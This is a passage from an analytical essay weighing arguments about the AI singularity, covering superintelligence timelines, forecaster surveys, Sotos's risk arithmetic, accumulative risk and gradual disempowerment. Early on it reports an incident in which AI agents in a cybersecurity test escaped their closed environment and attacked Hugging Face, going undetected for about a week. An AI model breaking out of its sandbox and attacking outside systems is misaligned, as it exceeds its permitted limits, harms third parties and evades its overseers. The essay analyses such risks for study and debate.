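Altman had argued in a June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", that the transformation would be gradual, with each new ability becoming routine as AI improved (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). On the podcast he said it would be "hugely positive". His version is clearly meant to reassure, because if the singularity has begun and life goes on as usual, there seems to be little to fear. Musk, who has warned about AI for years, used almost the same words. Hassabis claimed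 less than either of them, since being in the foothills of the singularity means not having reached it yet.

Just before Altman spoke, AI agents built on OpenAI's models had broken out of their closed environment during a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez asked Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, an advisory firm, whether the incident proved Altman right. Jackson thought it didn't. He would expect a singularity to involve an escape, but the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. The agents had been working on a task that people gave them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

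Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter gave a fuller rebuttal in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They took their definition of the singularity from Vinge, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself. They argued that OpenAI's systems do neither.

On self-improvement, they pointed out that a language model stops changing once its training ends. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the attack. To make it smarter, engineers would have to train it again with new data, tens of thousands of specialised chips and a lot of energy. AI models do help to write code and generate training data, but people start each round of training.

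Riemer and Peter are right that the model did not change itself, but recursive self-improvement doesn't require that. In Good's argument, one machine designs a better machine, and the first can stay as it was. The relevant question is therefore how much AI systems contribute to building the next model. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reports that leading models can already write and refine their own software, and that nobody knows whether these improvements can build on one another at an increasing rate. AI companies have begun to measure AI's share of the work, and people still set its direction.

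Riemer and Peter object to the idea that machines could "surpass" human intelligence. They argue that people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale, because human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs, while an AI model has no body and no stake in anything. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

This is a good reason to distrust a single score, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence, because people can compare performance one domain at a time. A machine that did better than the best humans at physics, persuasion, military planning and nearly everything else would meet Bostrom's definition even if intelligence couldn't be ranked on a single scale. The argument does count against Altman's claim about the present, because a system that fails at children's tasks hasn't passed people in nearly every domain.

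Both rebuttals also stress that the agents had no goals of their own. That matters for whether a machine has "woken up", but a system without its own goals can still cause harm. Musk's strawberry picker is only doing what somebody told it to do, and the harm comes from how it does it. Riemer and Peter accept something close to this. They blame OpenAI's "gross failure of security governance" and think it is worth worrying that AI systems sometimes act in ways nobody thought to prevent.

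The incident also shows that control is a matter of degree. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to July 11–13. OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. People could still stop the agents, but they took about a week to learn that there was a reason to.

According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up". Superintelligence doesn't require consciousness, however. Predictions about the future are indeed speculative, but that applies to calm forecasts as well as frightening ones.

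The scientist Gary Marcus more usefully complained that none of the executives had defined what they meant. Altman's gentle singularity is especially hard to test. If each new ability counts as a sign that it has begun, and ordinary life is supposed to continue meanwhile, almost any year of progress would fit. Marcus also argued that nobody has lost control, since people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and greed is the main reason they don't. Stross and Chiang would probably be less reassured, since being able to shut AI off doesn't help much if the companies that control it have strong reasons not to.

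Bostrom took a middle position. He told Business Insider that AI was showing the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but couldn't yet keep learning as it worked, so using it was like having a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day. He also compared entering the singularity to falling into a black hole. Someone who crosses the event horizon can never return, although everything looks the same at that moment. If the comparison holds, the fact that life still looks normal is no evidence that the singularity hasn't begun or that it would be harmless.

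### When ordinary AI is the danger

Some critics who say that AI's harms are already here, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu, want to redirect attention to those harms. A more radical reply is that ordinary AI is indeed what matters, and that it might itself be an existential risk.

John Sotos defends one form of this reply in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, distinguishes an intelligence from the tools through which it acts. An intelligence cut off from the world can't hurt anyone, however clever it is. Joseph Stalin was not a superintelligence, but he killed about a million people in 1937 and 1938 through the Soviet security apparatus. Sotos remarks that Stalin, with the same brain, could not have done so in Switzerland.

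The most dangerous tools, such as nuclear weapons and engineered microbes, already exist, and people control them. Sotos is most afraid of people who use "savant" software, his term for a program that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains. Pocket calculators and programs that predict how proteins fold are both savants. He reasons that a superintelligence would have to be excellent at biology, so software excellent at biology must come first. Malicious people could then use that software to design a plague before any superintelligence existed. Smith likewise says he is far more worried about AI-assisted bioterrorism than about autonomous AI.

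Sotos supports his case with a calculation. Suppose N people are able to end civilisation, and each independently has the same small chance P of doing so in any year. The chance that civilisation lasts t years is then (1 − P)^(Nt). The median lifetime is the t for which this chance is one half:

t = ln(0.5) / (N ln(1 − P))

If 3,000 molecular biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of destroying the world, its median lifetime is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence exactly as dangerous as one biologist shortens that by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and one more equally dangerous agent shortens it by less than seven hours. The loss is almost proportional to 1/N², where N is the number of dangerous agents, so such a superintelligence adds very little risk to a world that many people can already destroy.

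The weak point is the assumption that a superintelligence would be about as dangerous as one biologist. Sotos also considers a far more murderous machine, with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, and treats it as equivalent to 50,000 extra biologists. By his formula, adding this machine cuts the median lifetime of the 3,000-biologist world from 231 years to about 13. He answers that a world with 50,000 such biologists is nearer and more probable than murderous software. That may be true, but it is a forecast that the formula can't establish.

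Sotos's advice doesn't depend much on these numbers. He wants governments to make dangerous tools harder to misuse, which would help against terrorists now and perhaps against a superintelligence later. Even a brilliant machine might need something it couldn't get at once, such as seven billion doses of a new smallpox, and the delay would give people a chance to stop it. This seems sensible but limited. Sotos also counts words among the tools, since they can start wars, and no government can lock up words as it does warheads. A superintelligence might also invent tools that nobody had thought to guard against.

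Sotos has a sudden catastrophe in mind, but existential risk could also build up slowly from many smaller AI-caused harms. This is called accumulative risk, a term associated with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and lost jobs, even if each were survivable alone, could together weaken a society until it collapsed under a shock it would once have withstood.

In a toy example of how this could work, a society starts with a reserve of 100 points, representing trust, savings, working institutions and so on. AI-related harms remove 8 points a year and repairs restore 5, so the reserve falls by 3 a year. The society recovers from a crisis that removes 60 points in year 5, when the reserve is 85, but collapses if the same crisis comes in year 15, when the reserve is 55. Neither the crisis nor any single harm would have looked like an existential risk.

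The outcome depends heavily on the rate of repair. If repairs restored 8 points a year, the reserve would stay at 100 and no damage would accumulate. Sceptics can fairly say that societies learn. Banks improve their checks after a wave of fraud, and voters punish governments that ignore unemployment. A believer in accumulative risk has to explain why the damage would exceed these repairs for years. The collapse would also have to be permanent to count as existential, and people have recovered from many past collapses.

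Gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025, is a related idea that doesn't need a collapse at all. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. As AI gets better and cheaper, each institution can replace some of these people, and competition pushes it to do so even if its leaders would rather not.
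3. People who are no longer needed have less bargaining power. A strike by workers whom nobody employs has no effect.
4. Institutions then drift away from what people want. The losses reinforce one another, because the richest companies can influence the laws that were supposed to restrain them.
5. Eventually people can't regain control, although no AI system ever rebelled and no single decision seemed disastrous.

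Stross had already noticed part of the second step when he said that companies keep each human only as long as that person does a task more efficiently than software. The argument also makes "we survived corporations" much less reassuring, since we survived them partly because they depended on people, and in this scenario AI ends that dependence. The programmer and lawyer Matthew Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, fears something similar for democracy. He thinks AI could gradually erode democracy just by concentrating capital further, even if the AI works as intended and no one uses it maliciously.

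One objection is that people's power doesn't come only from being useful. Pensioners don't work, but they vote, own property and have legal protection, and in many countries politicians court them. A population that lost its jobs might keep its rights in the same way. The reply is that pensioners live among workers and soldiers who expect to grow old themselves, and that nobody knows how long a state that didn't need its citizens for anything would respect their votes.

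There is also little sign of the process so far. Most executives in the survey mentioned earlier had seen no effect on employment at their firms. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the argument is about AI that can replace most workers, and the AI covered by the survey could not do that.

Gradual disempowerment is hard to present as a danger of ordinary AI, because a system that could run companies, ministries and armies without people would be far beyond the tools in today's offices. Such a system might also be good enough at AI research to help build a superintelligence within a few years or even months, before the gradual process had finished. The argument is strongest if AI becomes good enough to replace most people and then stays near that level for decades.

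## The claim that superintelligence is far off

The other common argument against worrying about superintelligence is that it is too far off to concern anyone alive today. Whether it is acceptable to ignore a distant danger is a separate question that depends partly on how distant the danger is.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known version of the claim comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who taught at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In *The case against killer robots*, a 2015 Splinter interview, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be overpopulated in a few hundred years if people ever colonised it, he said, and AI might turn evil "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now", though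 he didn't know. He later repeated the comparison on the question-and-answer site Quora, writing, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" HuffPost republished the answer as *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*.

Ng's estimate of hundreds or thousands of years was about evil or conscious machines. When he repeated the comparison in 2017, he said there was no clear path to sentient AI (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). Superintelligence doesn't require sentience or malice, so it could arrive much sooner than either.

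His technical reasons apply more directly. He told Splinter that translation programs had processed nearly every text that exists in both English and Chinese, yet translated far worse than people who had read a tiny fraction of that. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. His second reason, which he gave on Quora, was that almost all the economic value of the leading methods came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled, and that labelled examples are scarce. He was excited about methods that needed no labels, but said nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come.

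But if nobody can predict the breakthrough, nobody can know that it is centuries away. By 2020, the shortage of labels was no longer such an obstacle, because OpenAI's GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word in huge amounts of ordinary, unlabeled text. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), the computer scientist Oren Etzioni pointed out that people still learn from far less data than machines do. A child can start using a word after hearing it once. But Etzioni also wondered whether machines might reach intelligence by another route, just as a Boeing 747 flies without resembling a bird.

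### Etzioni's survey of AI fellows

In 2016 Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, surveyed senior researchers about when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March the professional society AAAI sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long records of significant work. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied. The head counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

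| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that standard, 92.5% of the fellows thought superintelligence was too distant to foresee, and he took this as evidence that experts did not regard it as a threat.

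The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell disagreed in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had answered the survey himself and chosen "more than 25 years", though he was already one of the best-known researchers warning about the danger. They argued that Etzioni could just as well have written the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Etzioni had asked only about dates, while Bostrom had also asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about consequences. More than half of those who replied to Bostrom saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity.

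The two surveys did not conflict on timing. More than half of Bostrom's respondents also gave a date more than 25 years away for a 50% chance of human-level AI. Bostrom's argument did not depend on an early arrival, and he thought the typical answers put too little probability on late dates.

Dafoe and Russell also warned against confident claims that a technology will never come. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This case shows that a leading expert's doubt may be a poor guide to how far off a technology is, though it doesn't show that AI will follow the same course.

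The fellows have been right so far, since none expected superintelligence within ten years and nobody had built an intellect that met Bostrom's definition by March 2026. The next category, 10 to 25 years, runs until 2041. But the survey can't support Ng's estimate that superintelligence is centuries away, because a fellow who expected it in 2045 and one who expected it in 2800 would have given the same answer.

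### Etzioni's canaries

By 2020 Etzioni had tired of what he called the "speculative back and forth" about dates. He proposed looking for early signs, which he compared to the canaries that miners once used to detect bad air. He told Stanford HAI that if the signs appeared, AI was "a lot closer than we thought", and if they didn't, it was still hypothetical, "decades, maybe even centuries out". He named four such signs in an article called "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization". The critical commentary *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces the whole article and answers it passage by passage.

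Etzioni's first "canary", or early sign that human-level AI is approaching, would be a program that sets its own learning problems. He thought "machine learning" was a misleading name, because people choose what the machine should learn, prepare the data and define success, and the machine then finds the statistical patterns. He compared the machine to a baby penguin whose parents catch the fish, chew it and put it in the chick's mouth.

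AI models already help build their successors. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026. They concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But people still decide what the next model is for. Etzioni's example of human learning began with a teenager who wants to drive so she can be independent of her parents, and no AI model has taken over that step of choosing the goal.

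**Self-driving cars.** Etzioni said this sign would appear only when cars drove as well as people, including in odd situations such as a wheelchair user crossing the street. By 2025 Waymo, Google's sister company, was carrying paying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles with nobody at the wheel. The cars stay within areas Waymo has prepared for, and remote staff can advise them in unclear situations. A human driver can manage in an unfamiliar country, so this sign too has appeared only in part.

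**AI doctors.** Programs could already read some medical images better than doctors in 2020, but Etzioni wanted a system that could also interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues. Tao Tu and colleagues at Google came close to the interviewing part in a 2025 paper in *Nature*. Actors playing patients had typed consultations with either an AI system or a family doctor, and specialist doctors rated the AI higher on most measures. Etzioni's standard has been only partly met, because typed conversations with actors are much easier than a day in a clinic, where a doctor has to examine people and take responsibility for what happens to them.

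**Limited Turing tests.** In Alan Turing's test, a person has to tell a machine from a human by conversation alone. Etzioni thought that passing the full test would mean human-level AI had already arrived, so he proposed easier versions as warnings. He told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy wouldn't go into his carry-on bag "because it is too large", and asked for advice. Alexa had no answer because it couldn't work out whether "it" meant the trophy or the bag. An AI that could hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic would count as the fourth canary.

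Today's chatbots have overcome this obstacle. They handle the trophy question easily and can talk about almost any subject at length. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a stricter experiment in which judges held five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

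Etzioni would probably not call that a true Turing test. He told Stanford HAI that he would first give the program the SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essay, and then methodically probe its weak spots. His interviewer, the philosopher John Etchemendy, thought programs did well on short tests mainly by fooling people.

One of the milestones Etzioni called canaries has been met, and three more are close. By his rule, human-level AI is nearer than he thought in 2020, when he wrote that researchers were decades away from an AI with the versatility of a five-year-old.

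A sceptic could reply that the fourth canary was a poor choice. One commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni* anticipated this, noting that developers could train a program to answer trophy-style questions without making it generally intelligent. In *Artificial Canaries*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone (2024) propose a more careful way of choosing such signs, which is to ask experts to draw a diagram of which advances depend on which others. A milestone in the diagram that many later advances depend on makes a better warning than one that merely looks impressive.

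Etzioni also claimed that after one of his warning signs appeared, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do. His critic replied that a system able to do a doctor's whole job would need so much general ability that human-level AI could hardly be far behind, so a more convincing sign would leave less time. The critic did not favor short timelines, and agreed in 2020 that machines probably wouldn't set their own learning problems within ten years.

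*New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum discussion of his article, adds two complications. Companies would have to solve some safety problems before putting self-driving cars and AI doctors into general use, and that work might help with later systems. Alternatively, the capability might exist while safety concerns kept the products off the market, and people watching for products would miss the sign.

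### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts range from next year to the second half of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different events, and almost none of them are predicting superintelligence itself.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a strict definition of AGI. The panel included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. AGI was defined as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists forecast whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and if so when.

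The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The condition makes the dates sound earlier than they are. To get the overall chance by a given year, one has to multiply by 0.8:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
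- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The overall chance reaches one half somewhere in the late 2050s. This is only a rough calculation, since it combines medians from separate answers.

AI Impacts also runs its own large survey of AI researchers. In December 2024, the median date respondents gave for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2042, assuming that science continues without major disruption. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such answers depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 round, the median was 2047 when the question was about all tasks, but 2116 when it was about automating all occupations, even though an occupation is mostly a collection of tasks.

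On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the median date for the first general AI system was October 2032 as of late July 2026. The system has to pass exams, write code, hold a long conversation with a suspicious judge and assemble a model car. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* considers this definition both too strict and too lax. Robotics lags behind other kinds of AI, so a system could be able to do most remote jobs before any system can assemble the model car. But a system could also pass every part and still be unable to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. People unusually interested in AI also seem to be overrepresented on the site.

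The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 all the group's members thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At roughly that point, an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human team without AI. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

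| Forecasters | What they are predicting | Condition | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | The same | 2047 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | No major disruption to science | 2042 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes four tests, including assembling a model car | None | October 2032 |
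| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI replaces a company's human AI researchers | No substantial deliberate slowdown | "Likely" in 2027 |

The last forecast is for an AI that is superhuman at research, and it does not directly cover plumbing, nursing or running a government. The forecasters expect such an AI to lead quickly to superintelligence, but someone who thinks self-improvement will stall could accept the 2027 date and still expect superintelligence much later.

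### How the shortest forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project became famous in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. Its forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported that the group had pushed its AGI forecast back to between 2029 and 2032.

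Forecast dates moved earlier again in April, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

The forecast relied heavily on METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks an AI model can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years of work to one. He had also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

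In May 2026, METR put the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Mythos model at about 3.1 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or about 645 times as long, so reaching it would take a little over nine doublings.

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working year | mid-2029 | August 2030 |
| Three working years | early 2030 | spring 2031 |

Kokotajlo's median was earlier than any of these dates, a result that an accelerating trend would produce. In August the group admitted this was a serious weakness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend will speed up. The group started using other measures, especially how much AI already speeds up programmers'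 work.

METR published a report on Anthropic on November 5. Its best guess was that progress had become twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. (One way to get that number is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.) That speedup came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

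Much of this update rests on evidence that outsiders can't check. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, saying it could help competitors. One sceptic said the report "is missing too much", and METR's own Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. METR also needs Anthropic's permission to do this kind of work.

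Even people who found the report convincing drew different conclusions. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said, speaking for himself, that there was a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government within six months. Mother Jones calls this an outlier, since most people who fear such disasters expect them in a few years rather than a few months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI blogger thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warned against plans that work only if the crucial events happen that year. He added that people often argue about "timelines" without agreeing on which event they mean.

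The median Metaculus forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) went from around 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032 in July 2026. The date moved later by about as much time as had passed, so Metaculus users thought AGI was about as far away as before.

### The forecasters' record

Forecasters have often underestimated AI on tests. In late 2025 the same expert panel predicted scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

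The miss looks smaller when counted in problems solved. A reader pointed out under the article that there were only 15 problems, so the new score meant five correct answers and a forecast of 14% meant about two. Earlier models had together solved three of the 15, though none had solved more than one. By this count, GPT-5.2 solved only two problems that no earlier model had solved.

Results are similar on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most, but Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also reports a score of 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025, which is even higher than the institute's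 figure.

Todd thinks he went wrong partly by misjudging low scores. If a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, though the first barely shows on a chart. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a collection of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy, started out flat in this way. A leading model scored 3.0% in May 2025, and OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% in September 2026.

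The largest apparent forecasting error was in mathematics research. In the December 2024 survey, researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof, and doing so could take years, but Todd counts hundreds of other important open problems that AI had solved by October.

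Other forecasts have been too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that tracks the most prominent predictions, had graded five by early September 2026 and marked four wrong. Elon Musk had said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had expected it to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Five famous predictions are a poor sample, because bold claims attract attention and are more likely to fail. Todd looked at more forecasts and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

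Forecasters who expected AI to improve slowly on tests were mostly wrong, while those who expected it to have little effect on GDP and employment by 2026 were right. Nobody has a comparable record for predicting AGI, because it hasn't arrived. A panel whose forecast for a coding test was five years too late may also be predicting AGI too late, but it could be right about AGI for a reason the tests don't measure.

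### Tests and ordinary work

One such reason is that tests are unusually tidy. To score thousands of answers automatically, researchers need problems with clear instructions and a clear right answer, and few problems at work have either. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares influential forecasts based on METR's tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The forecasts imply that by 2027 AI should complete tasks that take people years, but in the company data AI could manage only much shorter tasks. The gap widened between June and October 2026, when the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than the forecasts predicted.

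This is probably the best current evidence for longer timelines, because it comes from real work at companies with strong reasons to use AI well. But Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published figures of the same quality, and METR's estimate of faster progress was about Anthropic. Both findings can be true, since AI could double the speed of research by doing many short tasks while people handle the long ones. Research would then speed up well before companies could do without researchers.

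Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said that AI agents couldn't keep learning from experience as an employee does, and that they were still poor at using computers. He had also seen at Tesla how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a dependable product. Each further step in reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before.

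Small gains in reliability matter most in long tasks. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its jobs. At 99.9% it will finish about 90%, though a test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has a more basic objection. He doesn't think language models will lead to human-level intelligence, however large they get. They learn mainly from text, and he argues that this can't teach them how the physical world behaves or let them plan by imagining the effects of their actions. He favours systems that learn a model of the world from video and other sensory data. If LeCun is right, good scores on mathematics and programming tests are weak evidence of how close superintelligence is, because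 researchers would first have to make another method work. That could happen quickly, though, and his argument doesn't establish when.

*Superintelligence is coming soon*, a page on the sceptical website AI Myths, makes an older version of this objection. It argues that people have built only narrow AI, which is usually useless outside its own task and fails after even a minor change in the rules. That was a fair description of a chess program, but it no longer fits a model that can write software, discuss a medical history and explain a contract, even if it does some of these jobs unreliably.

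### What "far off" can now mean

Few forecasters still think human-level AI is hundreds of years away. That could still be true, since the median expert on the panel gives a 20% chance that its members won't agree before 2100 that AGI exists. But anyone defending Ng's timescale now needs a specific reason why progress will stop, such as LeCun's argument plus reasons to think the alternatives will fail too.

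The view that AGI is decades away is still respectable. The expert panel held it in the spring of 2026, and Naam's data give it some support. It is even safer to say that superintelligence is decades away, since it should arrive no earlier than AGI. How much later it arrives depends mainly on whether AI can speed up its own improvement.

However, the claim that superintelligence is far off is quite uncertain. In 2022, superforecasters gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2048 on the Metaculus definition, according to 80,000 Hours. By 2026, the superforecasters on the new panel gave about a 40% chance by 2047, on a definition that is harder to meet in most respects. Etzioni's 25-year horizon, counted from 2026, ends in 2051. By the experts' estimates, there is about a two in five chance that AGI will arrive before then.

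## The claim that self-improvement will stall

A company whose AI systems did all its research might reach superintelligence within months, or it might find each improvement harder than the last. Critics of the intelligence explosion expect something like the second outcome. They mostly accept that AI will keep getting better, but doubt that using AI to improve AI will make progress faster and faster. Some conclude that superintelligence will come very late or never.

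### A model of the disagreement

Let I stand for the capability of the best AI systems, starting at 1, and suppose that these systems do the research that improves them:

dI/dt = k I^p

The number k sets the initial pace, and the exponent p describes how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" the key issue, and p is a crude measure of those returns. With k = 0.1, capability at first grows by 10% a year whatever p is, but the curves for different values of p soon separate.

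| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | (no value) |

With p = 0.5, the growth rate falls to 6.7% a year by year 10. Capability keeps rising, so a "stall" in this sense is only a slowdown. With p = 1, the growth rate stays at 10%, which is ordinary exponential growth. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, points out that a savings account paying 1% interest also grows exponentially, but nobody calls it a wealth explosion. With p = 2, the growth rate doubles whenever capability doubles. The first doubling takes five years, the second takes two and a half, and so on, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. Real machines would level off at some point, but perhaps only after far surpassing people.

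Most objections to the intelligence explosion are reasons to think that p is below 1 or soon will be. A few are based on the view that no single number can represent intelligence.

### Do discoveries get harder too quickly?

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves gave one reason, the "complexity brake", in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), a reply to Kurzweil. They argued that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. Allen and Greaves thought that writing the software for a singularity would require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, and that the complexity brake would slow progress towards that understanding.

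In *AI Dangers* (2017), the computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi and the linguist Shalom Lappin give the example of a nematode worm. By 2006 researchers had mapped essentially all the connections in its nervous system, but they learned little from this about how its simple brain works.

The best reply is that engineers may not need to understand the brain. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out the argument and lists two other routes to the software, copying a brain or creating something equivalent from scratch. The builders of language models took the second of these. Their systems write programs and prove theorems, although neuroscientists still have no full theory of how people do either. Those systems are not yet equivalent to a human mind, so Allen and Greaves could still be right about the remaining work. But their brake applies mainly to neuroscience, and much of AI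 research has avoided it.

However, AI research could get harder as it advances. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the ones left are deeper and more cautious. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years (Moore's law), but the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad adds that AIs doing research would face this difficulty too, because it comes from the research problems and not from who works on them.

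He uses the chip figures against Bostrom, who wrote the speed of progress as a fraction:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

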